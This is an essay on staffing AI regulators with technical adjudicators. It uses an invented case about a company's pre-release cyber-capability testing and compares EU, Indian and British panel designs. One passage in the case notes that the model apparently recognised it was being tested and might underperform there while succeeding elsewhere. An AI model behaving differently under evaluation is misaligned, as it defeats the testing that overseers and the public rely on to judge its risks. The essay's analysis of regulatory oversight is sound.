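# Staffing AI regulators with technical adjudicators: expertise, independence and legitimacy

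## Technical adjudicators and the meaning of independence

An AI regulator is a public authority that applies AI law to particular companies and products. Depending on the country, it may demand documents, order a company to change a product, fine the company, or take the product off the market. Many of its disputes depend on technical judgement. For example, a lawyer cannot tell from a statute whether a company tested a model properly. The designers of such a body therefore have to decide whether some of the people who vote on its cases should be engineers or scientists, and where to find them. Finding them is awkward because many of the people able to judge how a leading AI company tests its models have worked for such a company, or might like to.

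A technical adjudicator is someone whom a government or regulator picks for subject expertise rather than legal training, and who has a vote in deciding a case. One who sits on a panel or tribunal is called a technical member, and usually sits beside a judicial member, who qualifies through experience as a judge or lawyer.

### A case to decide

Larkfield, an invented company, develops a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The law requires Larkfield to test the model for dangerous abilities before release. Larkfield spends three weeks checking whether the model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The model fails on nearly every attempt, and Larkfield releases it. Two months later, outside researchers give the same model better software tools and much more time per attempt, and it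 breaks in on about a third of its attempts. The regulator must decide whether Larkfield's testing before release was adequate.

Larkfield argues that its tests matched what other developers were doing at the time and that the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. The regulator's staff think any competent tester would have tried longer runs. There are also signs in the logs that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test can fail a task there but succeed at it elsewhere. "Adequate" is a legal term that a court will interpret, but applying it to these tests requires someone who knows how hard a tester should push a model before concluding that it lacks an ability, and how much more Larkfield could have learned in three weeks.

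People with very similar CVs could play quite different roles in this case. An investigator goes through Larkfield's records, reruns some of the tests and assembles the evidence that the company fell short. An expert witness gives an opinion as evidence, usually at the request of one side. For example, Larkfield might pay a former head of testing at another company to explain that three weeks was normal. A technical adviser helps the decision-makers understand the logs but has no vote, while the technical adjudicator does.

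In practice, these roles differ mostly in how the parties can answer them. Larkfield's lawyers can question an expert witness in front of the panel and challenge an investigator's report line by line. They may never hear what an adviser tells the panel in private, and they cannot cross-examine an adjudicator, whose mistakes become part of the decision. The formal difference is that only adjudicators vote, but three lawyers who cannot read the logs may adopt whatever their adviser tells them.

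### The four functions of a regulator

Regulation involves four kinds of work. Making rules means writing standards for everyone, such as a requirement that developers test a model with tools as good as a real attacker would have. Investigating means finding out what one company did. Deciding a case means applying the rules to that company, with consequences for it. Hearing appeals means checking that decision, which a court or a separate tribunal usually does.

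A single agency often makes rules, investigates and decides cases. This lets it draw on the knowledge of its investigators, who after a year of studying Larkfield's test logs understand them better than a newcomer would. But the investigators have also spent that year building a case, and few of them will want to conclude that it has no merit. An engineer who is an excellent investigator can therefore be a poor choice to vote on the same case.

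### Independence, impartiality and capture

Independence is the freedom of a regulator and its members from direction or pressure by government or industry. Suppose Larkfield is planning a large data centre in a region where the governing party needs votes, and a minister wants the regulator to drop its case. A panel that is independent of government can continue without any member losing their job or the agency losing its budget. A regulator that can run its own tests on Larkfield's model is more independent of industry than one that must ask Larkfield for the results.

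Impartiality is the absence of bias in a particular case, both in fact and as a fair-minded observer would see it. Such an observer could doubt the impartiality of a panel member who helped write the tests that Larkfield used, even if her position is secure and she is honest. Independence and impartiality can exist separately. An independent body can have a member who is partial in a given case, and a civil servant who answers to a minister can be impartial about a company that the minister has never heard of.

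Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of the companies it regulates. It can happen without a bribe or even a conscious favour. Over ten cases, a regulator might come to define adequate testing as "what the leading developers do" because everyone its staff talk to works for a leading developer. The revolving door is the movement of people in either direction between a regulator and those companies, such as the panel member who joined from Larkfield's competitor or the one who leaves next year for Larkfield's safety team. This movement might lead to capture, but whether it does is an empirical question, even though people often treat the movement itself as evidence of capture.

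To be legitimate, the body needs lawful authority to decide. The parties and the public also need good reason to accept its decisions, which is harder to define. A ruling against Larkfield may be overturned if the wrong official appointed the panel, even if the engineering analysis is sound. A panel of three former Larkfield employees may be lawfully appointed and its ruling legally valid, but hardly anyone outside the company will believe it.

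These aims conflict. Suppose a government worried about capture requires the panel to send every draft decision to a minister for approval. Larkfield then gains much less by befriending panel members, and industry influence over the panel may well fall. But the panel is no longer independent of government, and the minister with the data centre can stop the case with a phone call. Larkfield may also lobby the minister instead, in which case the panel has lost its independence from government without gaining independence from industry. Protecting the panel from ministers also has a drawback, because it then hears from few people outside the industry unless its designers arrange for others to watch it.

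The need for expertise complicates independence further. A ban on anyone who has ever worked for an AI company would make adjudicators much more independent of industry, but it would also exclude many of the people who have run the kind of test at issue.

### Who decides AI cases today

In the European Union, Larkfield's case would go to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Marcelin (2026), a researcher at the European Parliament, describes a split system in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the products people use. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate models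 that pose "systemic" risks and to assess those risks. The AI Office does this work within the Commission, and the Act defines it as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency.

The Office could not use its enforcement powers over model providers until 2 August 2026. Writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff at the end of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

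A case similar to Larkfield's is already under way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the number of recent safety incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The newsletter also summarises an open letter, whose backers include members of the European Parliament, which objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. A regulator that relies on such declarations has to take much of Larkfield's account on trust before it can judge whether the testing was adequate.

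The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, expanded the AI Office's powers. According to the law firm Cobalt, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation makes the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as its own chatbot, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control and AI in regulated products.

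The amendment also sets out a procedure for these systems. When the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it may open an investigation and must then notify the company. It can demand information, enter business premises, copy records and order access to the system itself. The company may offer commitments, and the Office can end the case by making them binding. If the case continues and the Office intends to find a breach, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company may see the Office's file, except for confidential information and internal documents. The Office then publishes its decision, including any penalty. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, as it can with fines on model providers.

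In Brussels, the same office investigates and decides cases, and only appeals go to an outside body. The Commission, which the office belongs to, also issues guidelines and judges whether industry codes of practice are adequate. The Office may appoint external experts and auditors, and a scientific panel advises it, but the new procedure gives none of them a vote.

The Office is more independent of some pressures than others. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. But the Commission is a political executive with other business, and Uuk reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that in November 2026 it was trying to interest the US government in a global agreement on AI. If Larkfield were American, a large fine on it would come during that effort. Nothing suggests that diplomacy has influenced a case so far, but enforcement is only four months old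 and there has been little to influence.

### The national authorities and Article 70

Article 70 of the AI Act, as amended, requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority (ai-act-law.eu, *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*). A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market. It can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, and it can impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems before sale.

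Both kinds of authority must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. Member states must give the authorities adequate money, people and technical resources. The authorities need enough permanent staff who understand AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and health and safety risks in depth, and who know the relevant standards and law. Member states must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff every two years.

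Article 70 lists the required skills fairly fully but contains little on independence. It sets no fixed terms of office, protection against dismissal or rule on later jobs, and it does not require anyone with technical knowledge to have a vote. The EU's data protection law is much stricter. It requires "complete independence" of supervisory authorities and forbids their members to take instructions from anybody.

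The looser wording leaves governments a lot of room. Hungary's government, for example, appointed the Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority, according to the country-by-country tracker from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. A minister may well be impartial about Larkfield, but it is hard to see how a minister could be independent of the government he or she belongs to.

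In the same tracker's latest EU-wide count, from 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had designated both authorities. The deadline for doing so was 2 August 2025. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated none. *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that Germany's implementing law, in force from 29 July 2026, gives the central role to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which probably brings the total to ten. Austria's Green party, which is in opposition, complained that the country had still named no authority by 30 July (Grüne, 2026).

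Sources conflict on Denmark. The tracker lists it among the nine and cites a Danish statute in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not appointed a national supervisor. A statute is better evidence than a news summary, and Denmark may instead lack a route for complaints, which is the subject of the newspaper's headline.

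Most countries are giving enforcement of the EU AI Act to existing regulators. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including some not yet on the Commission's lists, and found that two thirds of the countries spread the powers over sectoral authorities such as telecom, finance and data protection regulators. This matters a good deal for staffing because those bodies already have their own boards, appointment rules and habits. Poland is an exception, since its lower house passed a bill in June 2026 to create a new commission for AI.

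There is some time to get this right, because the 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But regulators already have to enforce the bans on certain practices and the duty to label AI-generated content.

Some of the best-known public bodies in the field do not decide cases. Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation were founded to test and study advanced models, largely under voluntary agreements with the developers. Neither can fine a company or hold back a release. Their staff may know more about testing than most regulators do, but if one of the institutes concluded that Larkfield's three weeks had been inadequate, it could tell Larkfield but could not stop it from selling the model.

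## Choosing which decisions experts should make, and in what role

To decide whether the testing was adequate, the panel in Larkfield's case must settle at least four questions of different kinds. An engineer's training helps much more with some of them than with others.

### Four questions behind one verdict

The case for giving an expert a vote is strongest on the factual question of what the tests measured. Suppose Larkfield made 50 attempts and the model broke in once. The observed success rate is 2%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as about 9% (at the usual 95% level of confidence). Even that upper limit applies only to attempts with the same tools and time limit, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed if an attacker let it run for two days. Someone who has run such tests sees this at once, and also knows where in the logs to look for signs that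 the model had recognised the test. Each side will bring a credible expert witness, and members who cannot follow the dispute may believe whichever witness sounds more confident. But some factual questions aren't technical, and a judge is probably better than an engineer at working out from emails when Larkfield's managers first saw a worrying log.

Estimating future harm from the tests means predicting who will use the model, how well companies will defend their networks and what attackers will try, and a specialist in AI testing knows only part of that. Specialists also have a mixed record as forecasters. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts typically gave about a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Generalists with strong forecasting records gave about 2%. An AI reached that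 standard in July 2025, so the experts' estimate was better than the generalists' but still far too low. That is some reason to let experts vote on predictions, but not to let one kind of expert do it alone. Someone who defends hospital networks may know more about the likely damage than the person who designs the tests. Any forecast that matters should be in the evidence, with its reasons, so that Larkfield can challenge it.

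What the statute requires is a question of law, and judges routinely answer such questions. Examples are whether "adequate" means as good as other developers' tests or as good as a careful developer could have managed, and whether the panel may consider research that came out after the release. An engineer can help by explaining what testers mean by a term such as "elicitation" (getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of), but only needs to be an adviser to do so.

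How much risk to accept is a value judgment, though it often looks technical. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99%, for example, raises the ceiling in Larkfield's test from about 9% to about 13%. Which level to use depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, and engineers have no better claim to decide that than the people whose networks are at risk. Engineers can say what another two weeks of testing would have cost and what it might have found. Ideally, the legislature, or the regulator in its general rules, sets the acceptable level of risk before any case arises. If neither has, the panel must choose, and a technical member will bring a tolerance for risk that may have formed while working at an AI company.

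A vote normally covers all four questions at once, but Australia's Competition Tribunal divides it. The Tribunal sits with a judge and two other members, who may be economists or business people. Under the Competition and Consumer Act, the presiding judge alone decides questions of law, including whether a question is one of law, and the majority decides everything else. An AI regulator could copy this and also require its panels to answer the four questions separately in writing. This would lead to more argument about how to classify questions, since "adequate" mixes fact and law, and companies will appeal over the classification. Value questions would also still go to a majority vote. Even so, a reader of the Larkfield decision could then tell whether the engineer's vote was based on the logs or on a view about risk.

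### Five places for an expert

The most powerful role is voting commissioner, a member of the small board that runs the agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, and some have been engineers or scientists. They make the rules, set policy and hear appeals from the commission's licensing boards. A commissioner who understands reactors can use that knowledge in all of this work, and one who helped write a testing rule knows what problems it was meant to catch. But five people cannot be expert in everything a regulator does, and their votes are subject to political pressure.

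An AI regulator should expect the kind of problem the commission had with Yucca Mountain, a planned nuclear waste store in Nevada. In 2010 a licensing board refused to let the Department of Energy withdraw its application. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer and one of the five commissioners, recused himself from the appeal because of earlier work on the project, and the other four split evenly. In 2011 the commission left the board's ruling in place but, citing its budget, told the board to wind up the case. The expertise that made Apostolakis valuable had come partly from the project in dispute, and the five-member commission had no one to replace him.

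A technical member of a first-instance panel hears individual cases but does not run the agency. The Unified Patent Court, which most EU countries share, has used such members since it opened in 2023. Its central division, which hears many challenges to the validity of patents, sits with two legally qualified judges and one technically qualified judge. The technical judge has a full vote and must have a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, as well as knowledge of civil procedure. The court's local divisions, which mostly hear infringement cases, sit with three legally qualified judges, and a technical judge joins them if a party asks or the panel wants one. The presiding judge, who is always legally qualified, breaks ties on these four-member panels, so a technical judge who persuades only one colleague loses if the presiding judge disagrees.

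This arrangement provides expertise when the court first decides what happened, and the court can choose a chemist for one case and a radio engineer for the next. But the two lawyers may follow their only technical colleague, so that one person decides the technical questions. That person may also rely on knowledge the parties have never heard. The court's founding agreement addresses this reliance on undisclosed knowledge by limiting decisions on the merits to facts and evidence on which the parties have had a chance to comment. Panels of this kind can also sit inside an agency, as the US patent board does, although that board's judges work under a political appointee.

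Experts can also vote on appeals. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears challenges to decisions by competition and sector regulators, as well as claims for damages. It normally sits as a panel of three. The chair has legal experience, and the other two members may come from the tribunal's chairs or from a list of ordinary members that includes economists, accountants and business people. All three vote and the majority decides. In a 2023 damages case that Royal Mail and BT brought against the lorry maker DAF, the economist on the panel, Derek Ridyard, dissented on whether Royal Mail had passed some of an overcharge on to its customers. The question was largely economic, and the judge who chaired the panel and the third member outvoted him, but the parties could read his reasons and use them on appeal.

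An expert on an appeal panel checks the regulator's reasoning without having helped to build the case. The value of this check depends on what the tribunal may review. If it can ask only whether the regulator followed a fair procedure and reached a rational conclusion, an engineer on the panel who thinks the conclusion is wrong can do little about it. In July 2026 the British government consulted on a middle course between this limited review and a full rehearing. Appeals over matters such as water and energy prices would move from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to the tribunal, which would ask whether a decision was "materially wrong". According to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026), the tribunal could cancel a decision and send it back but could not substitute its own.

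The same consultation proposes dropping the requirement that the tribunal's panels have three members. The law firm lists this among the changes to collective damages claims, so it is unclear whether it would apply to other cases, but the change could allow a panel with no economist, or with several. Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) warns that the tribunal would need enough members who understand price appeals. These depend on matters such as the cost of capital, which ordinary competition cases don't prepare anyone for.

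Appeals are also limited because someone has to bring them, and better staffing cannot change that. If a first-instance panel of lawyers misreads the logs and clears Larkfield, the company won't appeal, and the researchers who broke in may have no right to.

Courts have long used experts who do not vote. In ship collision cases, England's Admiralty Court can sit with nautical assessors, usually experienced mariners from Trinity House, the lighthouse authority. The judge asks them what a competent sailor would have done, then decides alone. The parties normally cannot call their own experts on the same points of seamanship, which saves time and avoids a contest between paid witnesses. This rule also gives the assessors a lot of influence. In the 2004 case of the *Bow Spring* and the *Manzanillo II*, the Court of Appeal held that fairness requires the judge to let the parties see the assessors'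 advice and comment on it.

Under that rule, Larkfield's lawyers could read an adviser's account of the logs and reply to it. But the judge still has to choose between them and may understand neither. An assessor therefore works best where the technical question is narrow and practitioners mostly agree on the answer. Testing AI models is new and far less settled than seamanship.

Members of advisory panels are furthest from the decision, and the EU's AI Act gives outside scientists this role. The European Commission selects the Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers. A 2025 regulation allows up to 60 members. They advise the AI Office and, as Marcelin notes, national market surveillance authorities that ask for help. The panel helps develop methods for evaluating models and gives opinions on which models pose systemic risk.

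The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can send the AI Office this reasoned warning if it has grounds to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate, after informing the board of member states' representatives. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

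Suppose the panel reads the outside researchers' results and sends an alert about Larkfield's model. Because of the word "may", the Commission can open an investigation the same week or do nothing. Some officials would hesitate to ignore a written warning from their own scientists, because it would look terrible if the model later caused harm. But that pressure is weak if nobody outside learns of the warning. An alert also comes at the start of a case, and the panel has no vote at the end. No scientist would decide an appeal either, because the judges of the EU's courts are lawyers.

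Most countries should combine these roles. But a country that can recruit only a handful of people able to read Larkfield's logs should put them on the first-instance panel. Appeal bodies often accept that panel's findings of fact, and an adviser's work is wasted on decision-makers who cannot tell when to disregard it. A wide advisory panel is still useful for spotting problems early, and it can include people who would never take a full-time public job.

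### India separates its regulator from its disputes

India's telecom regulator initially had most of these functions. In the 1990s the government opened the telephone market to private companies while its own Department of Telecommunications issued the licences and ran most of the network. Parliament created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997 to set tariffs, regulate how networks connect and decide disputes between operators. Its chair had to be a serving or former senior judge.

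But the most important disputes were with the government. In 1998 the Delhi High Court held that TRAI had no power to decide disputes between the government, as licensor, and its licensees. In January 2000 the same court struck down TRAI's attempt to make callers pay for calls to mobile phones, which would have moved revenue from the fixed-line operators to the mobile companies. By then the government both licensed the private companies and competed with them, and TRAI could not bind it.

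An ordinance issued on 24 January 2000, followed by an amending act of Parliament, moved disputes from TRAI to a new Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT). The tribunal could hear disputes between operators and, for the first time, between the government and its licensees. It could also hear appeals against TRAI's own decisions. A senior judge had to chair it. Up to two other members could be former top civil servants or people with experience of technology, telecoms, industry, commerce or administration, though India's Supreme Court later limited when tribunals may have technical members. TRAI kept responsibility for tariffs, interconnection rules and advice on licensing, and its chair no longer had to be a judge.

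The amendment also ended the term of every sitting member of TRAI, including the chair, with compensation of at most three months' pay. People still disagree about how to interpret this. Dividing the functions made sense because licensees needed somewhere to take disputes with the government. But TRAI had spent three years in conflict with the department, and the government could have moved disputes elsewhere without removing the regulator's members. They could have kept setting tariffs until their terms ended, perhaps with a new chair.

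For companies, the main change was a specialist forum whose orders also bound the government. Appeals went straight to the Supreme Court, and only on substantial questions of law. The choice of the tribunal's two non-judicial members therefore mattered more, because its findings of fact, including technical ones, were usually final. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the tribunal could not hear challenges to the validity of TRAI's regulations, so those went back to the High Courts, which have no technical members. An AI law that copies the Indian model should specify who reviews the regulator's rules as well as its decisions. Otherwise, Larkfield could end up in two courts if it challenged both the regulator's testing standard and the regulator's finding against it.

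### Britain reconsiders its merger panels

Britain is considering moving in the other direction. The CMA examines mergers in two phases. In the first, its staff usually decide whether there is a realistic prospect that a merger will substantially reduce competition. If there is, a group drawn from an independent panel of about 30 people takes over and decides whether such harm is more likely than not. The business secretary appoints the panel's members for their outside experience. At least two thirds of a group must agree before it can find that a merger is harmful. Similar groups run the CMA's in-depth investigations of whole markets.

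The UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation that opened in January, proposed to replace these groups with sub-committees of the CMA's board. Their members would be senior staff, non-executive directors and outside experts drawn from a new pool. The business secretary would again appoint the experts, who would keep a vote on the sub-committees they joined. At least half of each sub-committee would have to be non-executive directors or outside experts, and a senior member of staff could chair it. But because non-executive directors count towards the half, the rule would permit a sub-committee with no outside experts.

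The government's main argument is accountability. The CMA's leaders answer to Parliament for its performance but may not take part in two of its most important kinds of decision. The government thinks this is hard to explain to foreign businesses or the public. It also expects the change to make decisions faster and more consistent. The outside group currently has to formally decide matters such as information requests and redactions, which the case team would take over. The CMA has used a similar board model for its powers over large digital companies since January 2025.

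Critics reply that the panel is meant to be separate from the leadership. Freshfields' *UK government heralds major changes to UK merger control regime* argues that merging companies would lose a "fresh pair of eyes" and that nothing would compensate for removing one of the last significant constraints on the CMA's executives. The International Center for Law & Economics objects to abolishing the panel unless the Competition Appeal Tribunal gains the power to review merger decisions on their merits. The proposal would keep the tribunal to the narrower standard of judicial review.

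A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* is more concerned about ministers. They can legitimately influence the CMA's strategy, but the firm thinks the division between board and panel helps keep that influence out of individual cases. The concern is plausible, since the government pushed out the CMA's chair in January 2025. But the business secretary appoints both the board and the panel, so the existing system also depends on ministers choosing well.

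The consumer group Which? (2026) complains that several of the proposals lack evidence. That seems fair about the panels. The government's chapter on them gives no figures for the delay they cause or for how often they depart from the CMA's wider policy. The government's critics also have few figures, and a count of how often outside members disagreed with the staff would help both sides. Without one, the argument about judicial review is the most persuasive. If the tribunal cannot reopen the merits, the independent group is the last body that looks at the evidence afresh, and the staff whose case it tests would replace it.

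The reform is still only a plan. On 13 May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill that would give the board a role in these decisions (Menon, 2026, *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*). It had not yet formally responded to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. At the end of October the UK government's web page for *Refining our competition regime* still listed the feedback as under analysis and attributed the paper to the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The Bill does not appear to have reached Parliament, and the independent groups continue to decide in-depth merger cases.

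In the July consultation, the government also proposes to remove a rule separating investigators from decision-makers. When the CMA pursues a cartel or an abuse of market power, the officials who decide whether a company broke the law must currently be different from those who opened the investigation and issued the formal accusation. Clifford Chance warns that removing this rule risks confirmation bias. In Larkfield's case, the change would allow an engineer who had told colleagues in March that the testing looked inadequate to vote in November on whether it was adequate.

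## Setting the mix of judges and technical members

A government that puts engineers on the panel hearing Larkfield's case has to decide how many. On a panel of three, the profession with two seats can outvote the other. A court may also set aside the ruling if the panel was unlawfully composed.

Courts in several countries have ruled on the composition of mixed panels. Indian courts have done so most often, because parliament has moved a lot of work from courts to tribunals since the 1980s and lawyers have repeatedly sued to stop it.

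### The argument for a mix

In 1985 India's parliament provided for tribunals to hear disputes between civil servants and the government over matters such as promotion. It wanted to relieve the High Courts, the senior courts of the states, which had huge backlogs. The tribunals had judicial members and "administrative members", senior officials who were in effect the technical members because they knew how government departments work.

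When the Supreme Court of India (1997) reviewed the tribunal system in *L. Chandra Kumar v. Union of India*, it quoted an official committee's view that many tribunals lacked competence, objectivity and a judicial approach. Critics who wanted the appointment of administrative members to stop told the court that these members had little or no experience of deciding such disputes, that some were police officers, and that their terms ended just as they were learning the job.

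The seven judges refused. They reasoned that Parliament had created the tribunals expecting administrators and judges sitting together to have the specialised knowledge to decide cases quickly and well. A tribunal made up only of judges would defeat that purpose. They accepted that the tribunals had disappointed everyone but blamed weak supervision and poor appointments. They had little data to confirm or refute this, since nobody had carried out the study of tribunals that the court had called for four years earlier.

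They did limit what administrative members could do. The High Courts had to keep their power to review tribunal decisions. A single member could still hear routine cases, but any dispute about whether a statute or rule was constitutional had to go to at least two members, one of them judicial. For example, an administrative member sitting alone could decide who was next in line for promotion but could not strike down the promotion rules.

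### The test in R. Gandhi

The next big dispute concerned company law. In 2002 parliament passed an act creating a National Company Law Tribunal, with up to 62 members besides its president, and an appeal tribunal above it. The two tribunals would take over work that the High Courts had done for nearly a century, such as winding up failed companies. The Madras Bar Association challenged the act. In 2010 Justice Raveendran, writing for five Supreme Court judges in *Union of India Vs. R. Gandhi, President, Madras Bar Association*, set out a test.

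The right mix of judges and technical members depends first on who decided the cases before. Parliament may move most kinds of case from a court to a tribunal, but the tribunal must have the "independence, security and capacity" of a court. Its members must be as close as possible in rank and ability to the judges they replace.

The next question is whether the work needs specialised knowledge. If it does, technical members may sit beside judicial members. If parliament only wants faster hearings, including technical members is unconstitutional because it weakens judicial independence without adding expertise. Raveendran gave rent disputes and road accident claims as examples of work that needs only judges.

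Finally, the technical members must be experts in the tribunal's own field. Raveendran thought it made sense for electrical engineers to sit on the electricity tribunal and telecom engineers on TDSAT, the telecom tribunal, but not for general civil servants to sit on a company tribunal. The 2002 act also admitted people with 15 years' experience in "science, technology, economics, banking, industry", and he struck that out because such experience does not make someone an expert in company law.

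It would be easy to find panel members for Larkfield's case who meet the requirement of specialised knowledge, but harder to find members who are expert in the right field. A professor of machine learning who has never tested whether a model can break into a network may be little better placed than a banker on a company tribunal. Long experience is also a poor guide in such a young field. Raveendran wanted members to have "experience, maturity and status" as well as competence, but hardly anyone has spent 15 years testing large AI models for dangerous abilities.

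He didn't apply his own test very strictly. He found that the committee behind the 2002 act had given delay as its only reason for the change, and that judges alone could have done the work. Under his test, that should have ruled out technical members. Instead he let parliament decide whether to have them, and concentrated on who they could be.

His closing directions required judicial members to be High Court judges, district judges of at least five years' standing or lawyers with ten years in practice. Civil servants could be technical members only if they had reached one of the top two ranks, secretary or additional secretary, and knew the field. People with 15 years in areas such as accountancy, investment or corporate rescue could also qualify. Every bench of two had to include a judicial member. On larger benches, technical members could not outnumber judicial ones, so a bench of three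 needed at least two judicial members.

Raveendran saw the government as the main threat. The act let officials sit on the tribunal while keeping a right to return to their old ministry, and he thought a litigant could reasonably doubt the independence of such a member. He also described a steady transfer of High Court work to officials of ever lower rank. An engineer from a university has no ministry to return to, so the case for having judges outnumber her is weaker. Her past work for Larkfield's competitor is a bigger worry, and the ratio of judges to technical members doesn't address it.

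Parliament tried again in the Companies Act of 2013, and the bar association sued again. In *Madras Bar Association v. Union of India* (2015), five judges upheld both tribunals but struck down the qualifications for technical members, because the act had again let in joint secretaries, the rank below additional secretary. They also rejected the method of selection. The association had argued that the appeal tribunal should have no technical members at all. It had a precedent from 2014, when the court struck down a National Tax Tribunal that would have heard only substantial questions of law, partly because it doubted that accountants could handle them. The court let the company appeal tribunal keep its technical members because that tribunal would also hear disputes about facts.

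The company tribunals opened in June 2016, 14 years after the first act. Much of the delay came from arguments over who could sit on them.

### A technical majority in 2026

The Supreme Court of India considered a challenge to the ratio in March 2026. Bharti Telecom had cancelled about 28 million shares held by minority investors, paying them 163.25 rupees a share, according to the judgment in *Pannalal Bhansali v Bharti Telecom Limited*. The investors lost before an appeal bench of two technical members and one judicial member, and argued that R. Gandhi required a judicial majority. KNN's *NCLAT Order Not Invalid Just Due To Technical Member Majority* (2026) reports that two Supreme Court judges rejected this argument because the current Companies Act requires only one member of each kind. The judges noted that a judicial member had headed the bench and that its decision was unanimous, and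 they warned against treating technical members as inferior adjudicators.

Bar and Bench's *Statutory silence vs constitutional imperative* disputes the reasoning. The 2002 act also did not specify a ratio for larger benches, and the judges of 2010 imposed one because they thought the constitution required it. If it does, parliament cannot remove the requirement by omitting it again. On balance, the criticism seems right to me, since two judges cannot overrule five. The opposing view has some support, though, because Raveendran presented his directions as a list of defects in one act, which parliament has since replaced.

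For an AI law in India, the practical choice is to set the ratio of judges to technical members in the statute. If the law gives technical members a majority on a body that replaces a High Court, its drafters should expect a legal challenge that goes to a larger bench.

### Work that no court used to do

R. Gandhi is about bodies that take over a court's work. Most of an AI regulator's work is new, since courts did not previously examine how companies test models before release. Indian judges have changed their minds about how far the rules on composition apply to new work.

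India's information commissions hear complaints when a public body refuses someone a document. Under the Right to Information Act of 2005, commissioners are eminent people from fields such as law, science, journalism and management. In September 2012, in *Namit Sharma v. Union of India*, two Supreme Court judges called the commissions judicial tribunals and ordered them to sit in pairs, with one judicial member and one expert. They also ruled that only a current or former Supreme Court judge or High Court chief justice could head a commission.

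The court recalled the order a year later. Justice Patnaik (2013), who had also sat on the first bench, wrote in *Union Of India vs Namit Sharma* that the commissions do administrative work. They decide only whether someone may see information that a public body holds, and no court did this before 2005. They have to be fair, but so do many officials who aren't judges. He concluded that the act did not require judicial members and that the court should not have required them.

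Patnaik admitted that commissions had sometimes gone beyond the law, which was why the court had wanted judges on them. He proposed only that the chief commissioner send cases with difficult legal questions to a commissioner who knows law. One of the lawyers had pointed out that hearing every case in pairs would slow the commissions down, and Patnaik's solution avoids this.

The distinction between judicial and administrative work is not very convincing here, because an information commission can order the release of a company's trade secrets over its objections and can fine an official up to 25,000 rupees. Still, releasing a document is very different from fining a company several per cent of its turnover, and an AI regulator that imposes such fines resembles the Competition Commission of India more than an information commission.

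In 2014 the Competition Commission of India fined 14 carmakers about 25 billion rupees for restricting the supply of spare parts. The carmakers challenged the Competition Act itself. Their counsel argued that the Commission's work was overwhelmingly adjudicatory and that it had all the trappings of a court, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. In April 2019, in *Mahindra Electric Mobility v. Competition Commission of India*, the Delhi High Court saw the Commission as partly an administrative and expert body, but one that acts judicially when it issues final orders and penalties. The court therefore required at least one judicial member, but not a judicial majority, to be present and take part whenever the Commission makes such orders.

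The ruling also affected how a commission with an even number of members resolves a tie. The act gave the chair a casting vote. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2019), an Indian law firm, reported that the court objected to this on constitutional grounds because it thought members judging a case should have equal votes. The Unified Patent Court gives its presiding judge a casting vote on panels of four, so designers who copy the European model should check that their own courts will accept this.

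### When the judge's seat is empty

The Commission had no judicial member when the High Court ruled. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Competition Matters* (2020) pointed out that this raised doubts about the Commission's earlier decisions and its future hearings. The court gave the government six months to fill the vacancies.

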